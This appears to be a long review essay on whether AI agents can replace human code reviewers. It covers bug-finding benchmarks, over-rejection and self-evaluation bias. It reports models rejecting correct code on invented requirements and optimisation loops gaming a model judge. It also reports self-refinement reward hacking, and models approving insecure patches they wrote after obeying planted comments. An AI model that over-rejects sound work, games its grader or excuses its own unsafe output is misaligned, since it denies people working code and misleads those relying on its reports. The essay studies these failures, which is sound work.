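To replace human reviewers, agents have to catch the faults that people care about. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PROBE*, using 20 open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They searched the 18 months of changes after 1 January 2025 and found 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed and that were already present on that date. They then gave the code from 1 January 2025 to agents running ten different models, asked for a list of bugs, and compared the lists with what the maintainers had fixed.

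An agent asked to audit a whole project in one session found under 1% of these bugs. So the researchers divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and audited each group separately. GPT-5.6 Sol then did best, finding 20.8% of the bugs at a cost of $1,185. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed. Stronger models and longer reasoning raised the share of bugs found mainly by producing more findings, and hardly changed the share of findings that matched a fixed bug.

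The match rate was low even though most of the bugs that agents reported appear to be real. A panel of models tried to demonstrate a sample of them on real inputs and confirmed 84% of those that matched nothing on the maintainers' list. The researchers graded some of the same findings by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. Even a perfect bug finder would have had an estimated match rate of only 26 to 47%, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years. But at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would still be unfixed after a decade.

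Local errors, such as a wrong calculation or comparison, made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code with no branch for a kind of input the program was supposed to handle made up only 7.7% of the agents' findings but 18% of the maintainers' fixes. The yearly summary that still assumes dollars after the euro change would be a bug of this type. Bugs that someone has to find by looking at the output made up 0.7% of the agents' findings and 3.8% of the maintainers' fixes.

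All of the bugs on the maintainers' list were in code that the projects had already accepted, so they had got past whatever review the projects did. The maintainers found them over 18 months in which people were using the software. Nobody asked a human reviewer to find them by reading the code, so the result doesn't show that human reviewers do better than agents, and an agent that finds a fifth of the bugs from the code alone is useful. The experiment also tested audits of whole projects, whereas a reviewer of a single pull request has much less code to check and knows what the author was trying to do.

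Monperrus describes agent reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but PROBE is evidence against the claim that they are deterministic. When Paina and colleagues reran a model on the same code, only 57% of a run's findings appeared again for one model and 63% for another.

### Correct code that models reject

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting code that works. Defect catch is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer rejects, and over-rejection is the share of acceptable changes that it rejects. Both measures are needed because a reviewer that rejects everything has perfect defect catch but is useless.

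In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured both. They gave five models more than 700 short programming exercises, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. In one version the models answered only yes or no, and in another they also had to explain a rejection and supply a fix. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on two sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP.

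| Model | HumanEval, yes or no | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, yes or no | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

Asking models for reasons and a fix made them reject more correct programs in every comparison. It usually also helped them catch more faulty ones, though some models already caught most of these. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs when it answered only yes or no, and 0.6% when it had to explain its answer and repair the code. In almost half of the explanations for wrong rejections, models claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input on which the program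 would fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement they had added themselves.

Some of these rejections are defensible. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a written requirement may allow several behaviours, and that the solution they counted as correct may be only one of them. The models are also old, and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is a generation behind the Claude models that Paina and colleagues tested. Most importantly, agents can run code. When Jin and Chen ran the exercises' reference tests on both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overruled the rejection if the original passed, average over-rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. However, a reviewer of new code seldom has tests that someone else has already verified.

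Over-rejection causes a particular problem when an agent must revise its work until every reviewer is satisfied. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound changes, about 27% of sound changes get at least one needless objection. The agent then has to argue with the reviewer or change code that works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night.

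### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own reviewers

Developers of deployed reviewers know about false alarms and design against them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex. They wanted it to report a problem only when the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

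Here P is a probability and C is a loss, measured in minutes. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 10. If the comment has a 50% chance of being right, it is worth 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. At a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 10 − 8 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

OpenAI therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. This makes sense for an assistant, because a person who gets too many false alarms will stop reading the comments. It is less obviously right when no person also reviews the change. If a change is merged whenever the agent reports no problems, a suspected bug with a 20% chance of being real can go unreported and end up in the product.

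The reviewer examines every pull request inside OpenAI. It comments on 36% of those that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of these comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and the team takes the similar percentages as a sign that the reviewer isn't more lenient with Codex's work. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because the percentages are based only on the comments the reviewer made and leave out any fault that the model misses both as author and as reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues call the reviewer a support tool, "not a replacement for careful judgment".

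Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports more favourable figures. The share of the company's pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a team of reviewing agents. The agents found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect. This is far from the over-rejection Jin and Chen measured, and one likely reason is that separate agents check each finding before anyone sees it. But an engineer who ignores a bad comment doesn't mark it as incorrect, so the real error rate may be higher. The average review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes, which is much faster than waiting a day for a colleague.

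At launch, Anthropic said that the system wouldn't approve changes because that was "still a human call". Parts of the company have since stopped requiring a person to approve every change. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that a classifier now decides whether a change to Claude Code needs approval from nobody, one person or two, and that changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%.

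This is the best evidence here for letting agents take over much of review, since it comes from a team that reduced human reading and observed the results. But it compares one team with itself over four months, during which the models, the tests and the kind of work may all have changed. The total number of reverts may also have risen even though the share of changes reverted fell. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before. Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. The five special cases would not have caused a revert at least until a Swiss invoice was sent out in dollars.

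Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, estimates in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Like PROBE's, these are bugs that earlier checks had missed, so the estimate shows what agents add to human review. It can't show what would be lost without human reviewers, because that depends on the faults that people catch and agents miss. To measure those faults, a company would have to let agents alone approve a random sample of changes and track what happened to them. Clinton says that people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes, and that the company keeps human review for regulated or truly critical code.

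Human and automated reviewers sometimes miss the same bug. Tenki, a cloud company, quotes Anthropic's account of a bug in Claude Code that passed "multiple human and automated code reviews" and several kinds of tests. An executive at the chip maker AMD helped expose the problem by analysing 6,852 Claude Code sessions.

The people who still review Claude Code's changes check for less than reviewers used to. The publisher O'Reilly reports that for most pull requests they skim for obvious problems and violations of design principles, and assume that the agents have dealt with correctness. Design questions are now most of the human reviewer's job on the Claude Code team, whereas Monperrus would move them out of ordinary review altogether.

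## The view that a separate evaluator agent is enough

Monperrus would have an independent agent review each finished change. A second agent can also work alongside the first, criticizing the work and sending it back until it is good enough. On this view, if an agent judges its own work poorly, another agent should judge it instead, and people don't need to look at every change. The most detailed example is Anthropic's three-agent harness, which Prithvi Rajasekaran described in a March 2026 post. He wanted Claude to produce good web designs and to build complete applications without human intervention, but found that agents tended to praise their own output confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

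### Four criteria for a web page

Rajasekaran started with the look of web pages, where the problem was most visible because no test can tell whether a layout is good. One agent wrote a page from a user's request, and another scored it on four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do purple gradients over white cards.
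- Craft: whether the spacing, contrast, colours and type are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. He also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its judgments would match his preferences.

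The evaluator opened each page with Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a web browser. It moved around the page, took screenshots, scored it on each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator used each critique for its next version, deciding each time whether to refine the design or start again with a different one. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. In one run, Rajasekaran asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a polished dark page, much as he expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with pictures on the walls and doorways between rooms.

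### From one sentence to a working program

To build complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner and had the agents work on one feature at a time, in stages he calls sprints. The agents communicated through files.

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Its instructions tell it to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would carry over into everything that follows.
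2. The generator proposes what it will build in the next sprint and how to verify that it works. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. Only then does the generator write any code.
3. The generator builds the feature, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, and also tests the parts that users don't see, such as the database. It grades the sprint on the bugs it finds and on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.
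5. Each criterion has a hard threshold. If any score falls below its threshold, the sprint fails, and the generator gets detailed feedback and has to revise.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making simple video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best coding model. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to the controls. The harness's planner had turned his one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the games made with its program could be played. They still had flaws, such as a wall too high to jump over.

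The agreement for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator found faults that reading the code might not have revealed. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post, quotes its finding that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user began and ended the drag. The function to fill the rectangle existed, but nothing triggered it. In another case, the program tried to read the word "reorder" in a request as the number of an animation frame. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, say that a fault of this kind had passed the program's tests.

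The game-maker comparison is still weak evidence that the evaluator itself helped, because each arrangement was run only once and the harness also had a planner and about 22 times the budget. A single agent with $200 and an instruction to play the game before finishing might have done much better. A later run is better evidence. In that run, three agents using Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator tested its work before handing it over, but the evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

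Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, measured how much a critic adds when a small model revises its own web pages. Revising without a critique raised a model judge's score by 1.5%, and one round with critiques raised it by 6.2%. Part of the critique came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the one writing the pages, so the gain may be due as much to the critic's ability as to its separate role.

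### Making an evaluator sceptical

Rajasekaran makes a weaker claim than that a separate evaluator is enough. He says that separating the evaluator from the generator doesn't immediately remove leniency, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to be generous towards the output of language models. But he found that making a separate evaluator sceptical was "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work", and the generator then has specific criticism to work from. Prabaker and Wilson compare the evaluator to people who can recognise the flaws in a painting or a meal without being able to produce a better one.

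This claim is based on engineering experience. Rajasekaran gives no measurements of how a generator responds to the same amount of tuning. He also didn't test how much of the leniency is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds before he thought its grading was reasonable, and even then it missed small layout problems and bugs in less accessible features.

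Newer models also detect faults but lower their scores only slightly. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) altered five numbers in each of 60 research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. They then asked three Claude models of the 5.5 generation to review the papers and score them out of 100. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points. For the two smaller models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. Some reviews may have quoted a wrong number only in a summary, without objecting to it. Still, the errors would hardly have changed the decisions of a program that kept or rejected papers by score.

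A hard threshold helps only if the faults an evaluator finds bring the score below it. Rajasekaran's harness partly protects against faults that don't, because the agreement for each sprint lists specific behaviours to test. For example, a record button that doesn't record fails an item on that list, however good the rest of the program looks.

Rewriting the evaluator's instructions may not always work either. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of using model judges for contracts and code. One judge gave four points out of five to a library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi tried four revisions of this judge's instructions on 54 folders of code. The judge exactly matched the reference rating on 25 folders before the revisions and on 23 to 25 after them. Making it give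 its reasons before its score raised the number to 28. These differences are small, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well any of the revisions worked. Rajasekaran got a good evaluator after a few rounds of tuning, but Wahi's results suggest that other teams shouldn't count on doing the same.

### What the generator and evaluator still shared

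The generator and evaluator had separate conversations and instructions, but they ran the same model. Prabaker and Wilson say that the harness regularly put the original specification into both agents' sessions. In the web-page experiments, Rajasekaran gave both agents the same four criteria. When the agents built applications, the generator also helped write the agreement that the evaluator would use to grade its work.

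The running program and Rajasekaran both provided checks from outside the agents. The program either recorded sound or didn't, whatever the agents thought of it. Rajasekaran wrote the criteria, scored the examples and corrected the evaluator where it disagreed with him. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* also notes that people remain important for calibrating the evaluator and checking quality. Most of this human work comes before a run, so the agents can then build for hours unattended. Morris would describe Rajasekaran as "on the loop".

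In both versions of the game maker, users had to create characters and objects before they could fill a level, but nothing on the screen told them so. The planner, generator and evaluator all left this as it was, and Rajasekaran discovered it by using the program. He attributes it to a gap in the underlying model's sense of what makes a good product. The music program's evaluator could check that the controls worked, but Claude can't hear, so people had to listen to the results to establish that the music was poor.

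The shared criteria also make it harder to tell how much the evaluation improved the pages. The first version of a page, before any feedback, was already noticeably better than one that Claude produced without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good design was. The wording of the criteria also affected the pages in ways that Rajasekaran hadn't expected. When the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the pages started to look alike.

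Criteria written by a model can favour the wrong work. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote its own criteria for judging how a text should continue, then used them to score continuations. It gave those by models an average of 7.6 and those by human experts 3.4. Another model then repeatedly revised the guidance for writing criteria, using examples where the experts had lost. After that, the experts averaged 5.0 and the models 2.7. The revisions were aimed at this result, so the reversal doesn't prove that the new criteria would favour good writing elsewhere. The correction was partly automatic, but it still depended on texts that people had written.

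If the invoicing company used Anthropic's harness for its euro request, the planner, which is instructed to be ambitious, might specify a program that handles any currency. The evaluator would then have grounds to reject five special cases for euros. If the planner took the request literally, the evaluator would probably approve the special cases. In both cases, the verdict would depend on the planner's guess about what the company wanted, and none of the three agents would have been given any information about Switzerland.

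A stronger model doesn't change this, but it does change when an evaluator is worth using. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic's generator could do alone many tasks that had previously needed an evaluator. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the program only after the generator had finished building it. He concluded that an evaluator is unnecessary on tasks the model already does reliably, but still worth using on harder ones. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the more general point that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date.

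### How a score can rise without the work improving

The evaluator's scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, while the designs tended to become more complicated. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. An evaluator's score can rise faster than the quality of the work.

Luck is the simplest reason a score can rise without the code improving. Suppose a generator produces ten versions that all deserve 7 out of 10, and the evaluator's scores vary randomly around 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten scores will be about 7.8 on average. Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring version will see a false improvement of about 0.8 points. Scoring that version again would reveal this, because the new score would be 7 on average.

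*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this kind of inflation in loops that keep a change if it scores better on a fixed set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final program scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on tasks held back from the loop. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

A score can also rise because the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. If it gives half a point too much to pages with dark backgrounds, its critiques will push the generator towards dark backgrounds, and scoring the page again will only repeat the mistake. Such an error is dangerous when it favours something the generator can easily supply. It does no harm if it affects every version equally. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, expresses this harmless case as R̂ = R + c, where R is the true quality, R̂ is the evaluator's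 score and c is a constant. The scores are too high, but the best version still comes first.

Two experiments from 2024 show this happening. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences, list the errors in their own translations and revise them for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if the model gave it a better score. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 and a human rater both scored it −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. After two revisions, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "added" had become "elaborated", but the meaning was still wrong. GPT-4 now scored the translation 0, while the human rater gave it −11 again.

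GPT-4 was able to correct this sentence when a separate program with the right translation marked where the errors were and how serious they were. With that feedback, GPT-4 reached −1 in two revisions. Across the translation tests, Xu and colleagues found that self-revision made the text more fluent but left its measured quality about the same.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays for five rounds. Human annotators rated the versions without knowing how they were produced. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds,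 but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds.

These results are partly encouraging for Anthropic's harness, which uses much stronger models and gives the evaluator its own conversation. But it still uses the same model for both roles, and Pan and colleagues suspected that a shared model leads author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. They didn't test two different models, so their experiment can't show how much sharing a model matters.

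### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Later models still need outside feedback. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, with a checklist for each answer. Most models improved little over five rounds of revising on their own, but much more when told what was missing. They had trouble identifying which checklist items they had failed to meet. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that a self-improvement loop can only get as good as its evaluator.

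Repeated revision doesn't always go wrong. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times each. With randomness turned down, the first revision changed about 6% of the text, and the last changed almost nothing. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final one every time. However, no person rated them, and GPT-5.5 wasn't trying to raise a score, which may be one reason its changes shrank.

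In *HLER* (2026), agents wrote economics papers and revised them for a model reviewer. Over 12 runs, the average review score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity improved by 2.1 points, but novelty by only 0.3. Xu and colleagues' translations had similarly become more fluent without becoming more accurate.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports stronger evidence of real improvement. Its reviewer's average score for 30 papers rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revisions. A different automated reviewer from outside the loop showed the same upward trend, which *AppliedScientist* interprets as a sign of real improvement. But different models can favor the same kinds of writing. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), models rewrote 60 conference papers once without doing any new research, and each of three reviewer models raised more scores than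 it lowered. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The agent in *AppliedScientist* could run code and design new experiments, so some of the improvement may well be real, but other model reviewers can't establish how much.

Wahi describes a loop in commercial use that rewrote an agent's instructions to get more of its explanations accepted by a judge. The loop told the agent to start each explanation with terms that the judge favored. The share accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects. Another commercial loop was supposed to improve a judge's own instructions but replaced them with a placeholder. The surrounding software could no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a 3 for everything. The loop kept the change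 because the 3s were closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been.

Wahi's best result came from 100 contract cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases the loop used and by 10.5 on 19 cases it didn't use. This is good evidence that the loop hadn't just memorised its cases. But a model judged both groups, and a consistent error in its judgments would have raised both pass rates.

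The closest parallel to Rajasekaran's web pages is another of Sansford and colleagues' experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pages, criticised them from screenshots and code, and revised them. The average score rose from 7.58 to 7.96 after one round, 8.02 after two and 8.05 after three, a total gain of 6.1%. Keeping the highest-scoring version of each page raised the gain to 10.8%. Some of the extra gain is probably real, since later versions can be worse than earlier ones. But the same judge picked the best version and supplied its score, so some of it is probably luck, as in the example of the ten equal versions. Where people clearly preferred one of two pages, the judge agreed with them 69.5% of the time and disagreed 22% of the time. Errors of that size can cancel out over hundreds of pages if they are random, but not if the judge favours the same kinds of pages as the author.

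The code quality scores matter more for the direction of a design. When the small model wrote the pages, the appearance score rose by 10.4% over three rounds, while the code quality score fell by 3.2%. The critic's instructions put what users can see ahead of the state of the code. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote the pages, code quality rose by 6.4%, so a decline isn't inevitable. Someone looking only at the small model's finished pages would have seen steady improvement, and whoever changed the code next would have had to deal with the decline.

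## Whether models judge their own work fairly

Rajasekaran saw agents praise their own mediocre work and used a separate evaluator to judge it instead. A model can judge its own work badly in at least three ways, which people often treat as the same problem.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. Researchers measure it by showing a model its own answer next to someone else's, without saying who wrote which, and checking whether it picks its own more often than the quality of the answers justifies. Self-attribution bias is the extra leniency a model shows when the conversation presents work as its own. Researchers measure it by presenting the same piece of work in two ways, once as the model's own and once not. A model can also fail to correct its own errors, however it rates them. Researchers measure this by asking the model to go over its work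 again, then running tests it hasn't seen to count how many faulty pieces of work it repaired and how many sound ones it broke.

The invoicing company's agent could have any of these weaknesses without the others. It might prefer another model's single list of currencies to its own five special cases, but still rate the special cases too highly when they appear in its own conversation. Or it might review the special cases harshly but overlook the yearly summary, which assumes amounts are in dollars.

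### Rating the same patch inside and outside the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For their main experiment on code, they took SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model received an issue with the relevant files and wrote a patch, which is a set of edits meant to fix the problem. It then rated the patch's correctness out of 10 in one of three arrangements:

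- **The same reply.** The user asks the model to write a patch and rate it in a single response.
- **A later turn.** The patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier output, and the user's next message asks for a rating.
- **A new context.** The model sees the patch in a fresh conversation, inside the user's message, with no sign of who wrote it.

The bias for a patch is Δ = r_self − r_base, where r_self is the rating in either of the first two arrangements and r_base is the rating in the new context. If a model rates its patch 8 in the conversation that produced it and 5 in a new one, Δ is 3. The patch is the same both times, so its quality and style can't explain the difference.

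The researchers ran each issue's tests to find out which patches were correct, then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings would score 1 and random ratings about 0.5. The ratings scored 0.99 when given in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply.

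AUROC fell because the models raised their ratings of incorrect patches more than their ratings of correct ones. If they had added a point to every rating, AUROC would not have changed, because the order would have stayed the same. The uneven increase is worse in a reviewer because it most helps the patches that the reviewer is supposed to stop.

The AUROC of 0.99 and Jin and Chen's finding that models reject a large share of correct programs can both be true, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. A judge that gave every correct patch a 4 and every incorrect one a 2 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but would reject every patch if the pass mark were 5. These particular patches may also have been easy to tell apart.

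In a second experiment on security, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, written as if by a maintainer, that told the model to do something unsafe, such as building database commands in a way that attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, and asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. Some changes were even larger in simulated office work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 after apparently leaking it itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

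### Having written the patch and being told so

Khullar and colleagues tested whether the bias came just from asking for the rating in a follow-up question. They put patches by other models into the conversation as if the rating model had written them, and the bias in rating code correctness mostly disappeared. The bias therefore seems to depend on the model having actually written the patch, perhaps because it recognises its own work in some way, though the experiments don't establish how.

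This loss appears only when the agent reviews what it has just written, so developers can miss it when they test a reviewer before using it. They usually test on a fixed set of patches, many of them by other authors. On such a set, AUROC was 0.99 in all three arrangements, so a developer would wrongly conclude that asking for a review in the same conversation is harmless.

The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating in this comparison. According to the text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge throughout, but according to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, the ratings of own and others' patches came from different judges, which could explain some of the difference between them. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 and 0.92 is more reliable, because in either case the same model rated its own patches in all three arrangements.

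Merely telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers said that the model itself had written an insecure patch, said that another model had, or named no author. Across the three versions, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

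Every model showed the bias in some settings but not in all of them. In a side experiment, the models judged essays they had not written. Seven of the ten were harsher on average when the conversation presented an essay as their own.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts are simple. A model wrote each patch in one action, whereas a coding agent may work for hundreds of steps, run tests and lose the early part of the conversation when the harness shortens it. Nobody has measured whether the bias grows or shrinks under those conditions. The models tested are also a year or more behind the current ones. Still, a harness can easily remedy the bias by copying the finished patch into a new conversation before asking for a rating, as Anthropic's harness in effect did by giving the evaluator its own conversation. Developers ask for the rating in the same conversation because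 this is simpler to set up and saves money by letting the model reuse its earlier processing.

### When a model prefers its own answer

Moving the patch to a new conversation does nothing about self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Researchers test for it by having models compare texts without telling them who wrote which. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that, when comparing summaries of news articles, models such as GPT-4 could identify their own better than chance and tended to prefer them. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

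A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later researchers used questions with known answers and looked only at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and another model's was right. In these cases, a vote for its own answer is a mistake, whatever the reason.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this doesn't isolate self-preference. If a model answered a question wrongly, it probably finds that question hard, and it will also find it hard to judge answers to it. It may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. They therefore added a control. They removed the judge's wrong answer, put in a different model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge compare that with the same correct answer. In their notation, the effect of self-preference on question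 *x* is

Δs(x) = s(x, own wrong answer, right answer) − s(x, other model's wrong answer, right answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer. The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but the second contains nothing of the judge's own to prefer.

On a set of short programming exercises, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own faulty programs 15.3% of the vote on average. It gave other models' faulty programs almost as much, so only half a percentage point remained as self-preference. The larger Qwen2.5-72B gave its own faulty programs 25.8%, and 10.3 points of that remained after the same control. Without the control, both models would have counted as biased.

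Across 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference varied by task and model. On the programming exercises, seven of eleven models still favoured their own faulty programs, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4's vote share for its own inferior summaries was 18 to 23 points lower than for other models' inferior summaries. The original evidence for self-preference is therefore among the weakest once the control is in place, although another model, GPT-5, labelled the summaries as inferior.

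The control doesn't fully isolate the bias, because some wrong answers to a question may be more convincing than others. A model may be especially likely to accept the kind of mistake it makes itself, whoever wrote the answer. The researchers partly checked for this by using only other models' answers that made the same error, and got similar results. Earlier work had reported that reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias. The researchers found that it did for some models but made Qwen models more biased.

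The 89.6% means that most of the votes for the model's own wrong answers were ordinary errors of judgment, which the model also makes about work that isn't its own. This is not evidence that self-review works well. The 25.8% is a better guide to whether Qwen2.5-72B will pass its own faulty program, because a missed fault does the same harm whether the cause was bias or ignorance.

### Models that prefer other models' work

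Models can also be biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two other models scored the answers out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw its own answer beside an equal one, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted how often the judge chose one given answer both times when neither was its own.

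Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the other extreme, chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. But only three of the 100 tasks involved writing code, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately, so some pairs scored as equal probably weren't equal.

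*Style, Not Self* (2026) had Claude choose between its own solutions to short programming exercises and DeepSeek's, without telling it who had written them. Claude chose its own 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral model did. Much of this difference came from a preference for documentation. When only one of the two programs contained a written description of what it did, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Claude showed no preference for its own programs over Gemini's, which are also documented. Its preference over DeepSeek's programs disappeared when the researchers removed surface features such as documentation. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, chose the other model's solution in 62 to 72% of cases.

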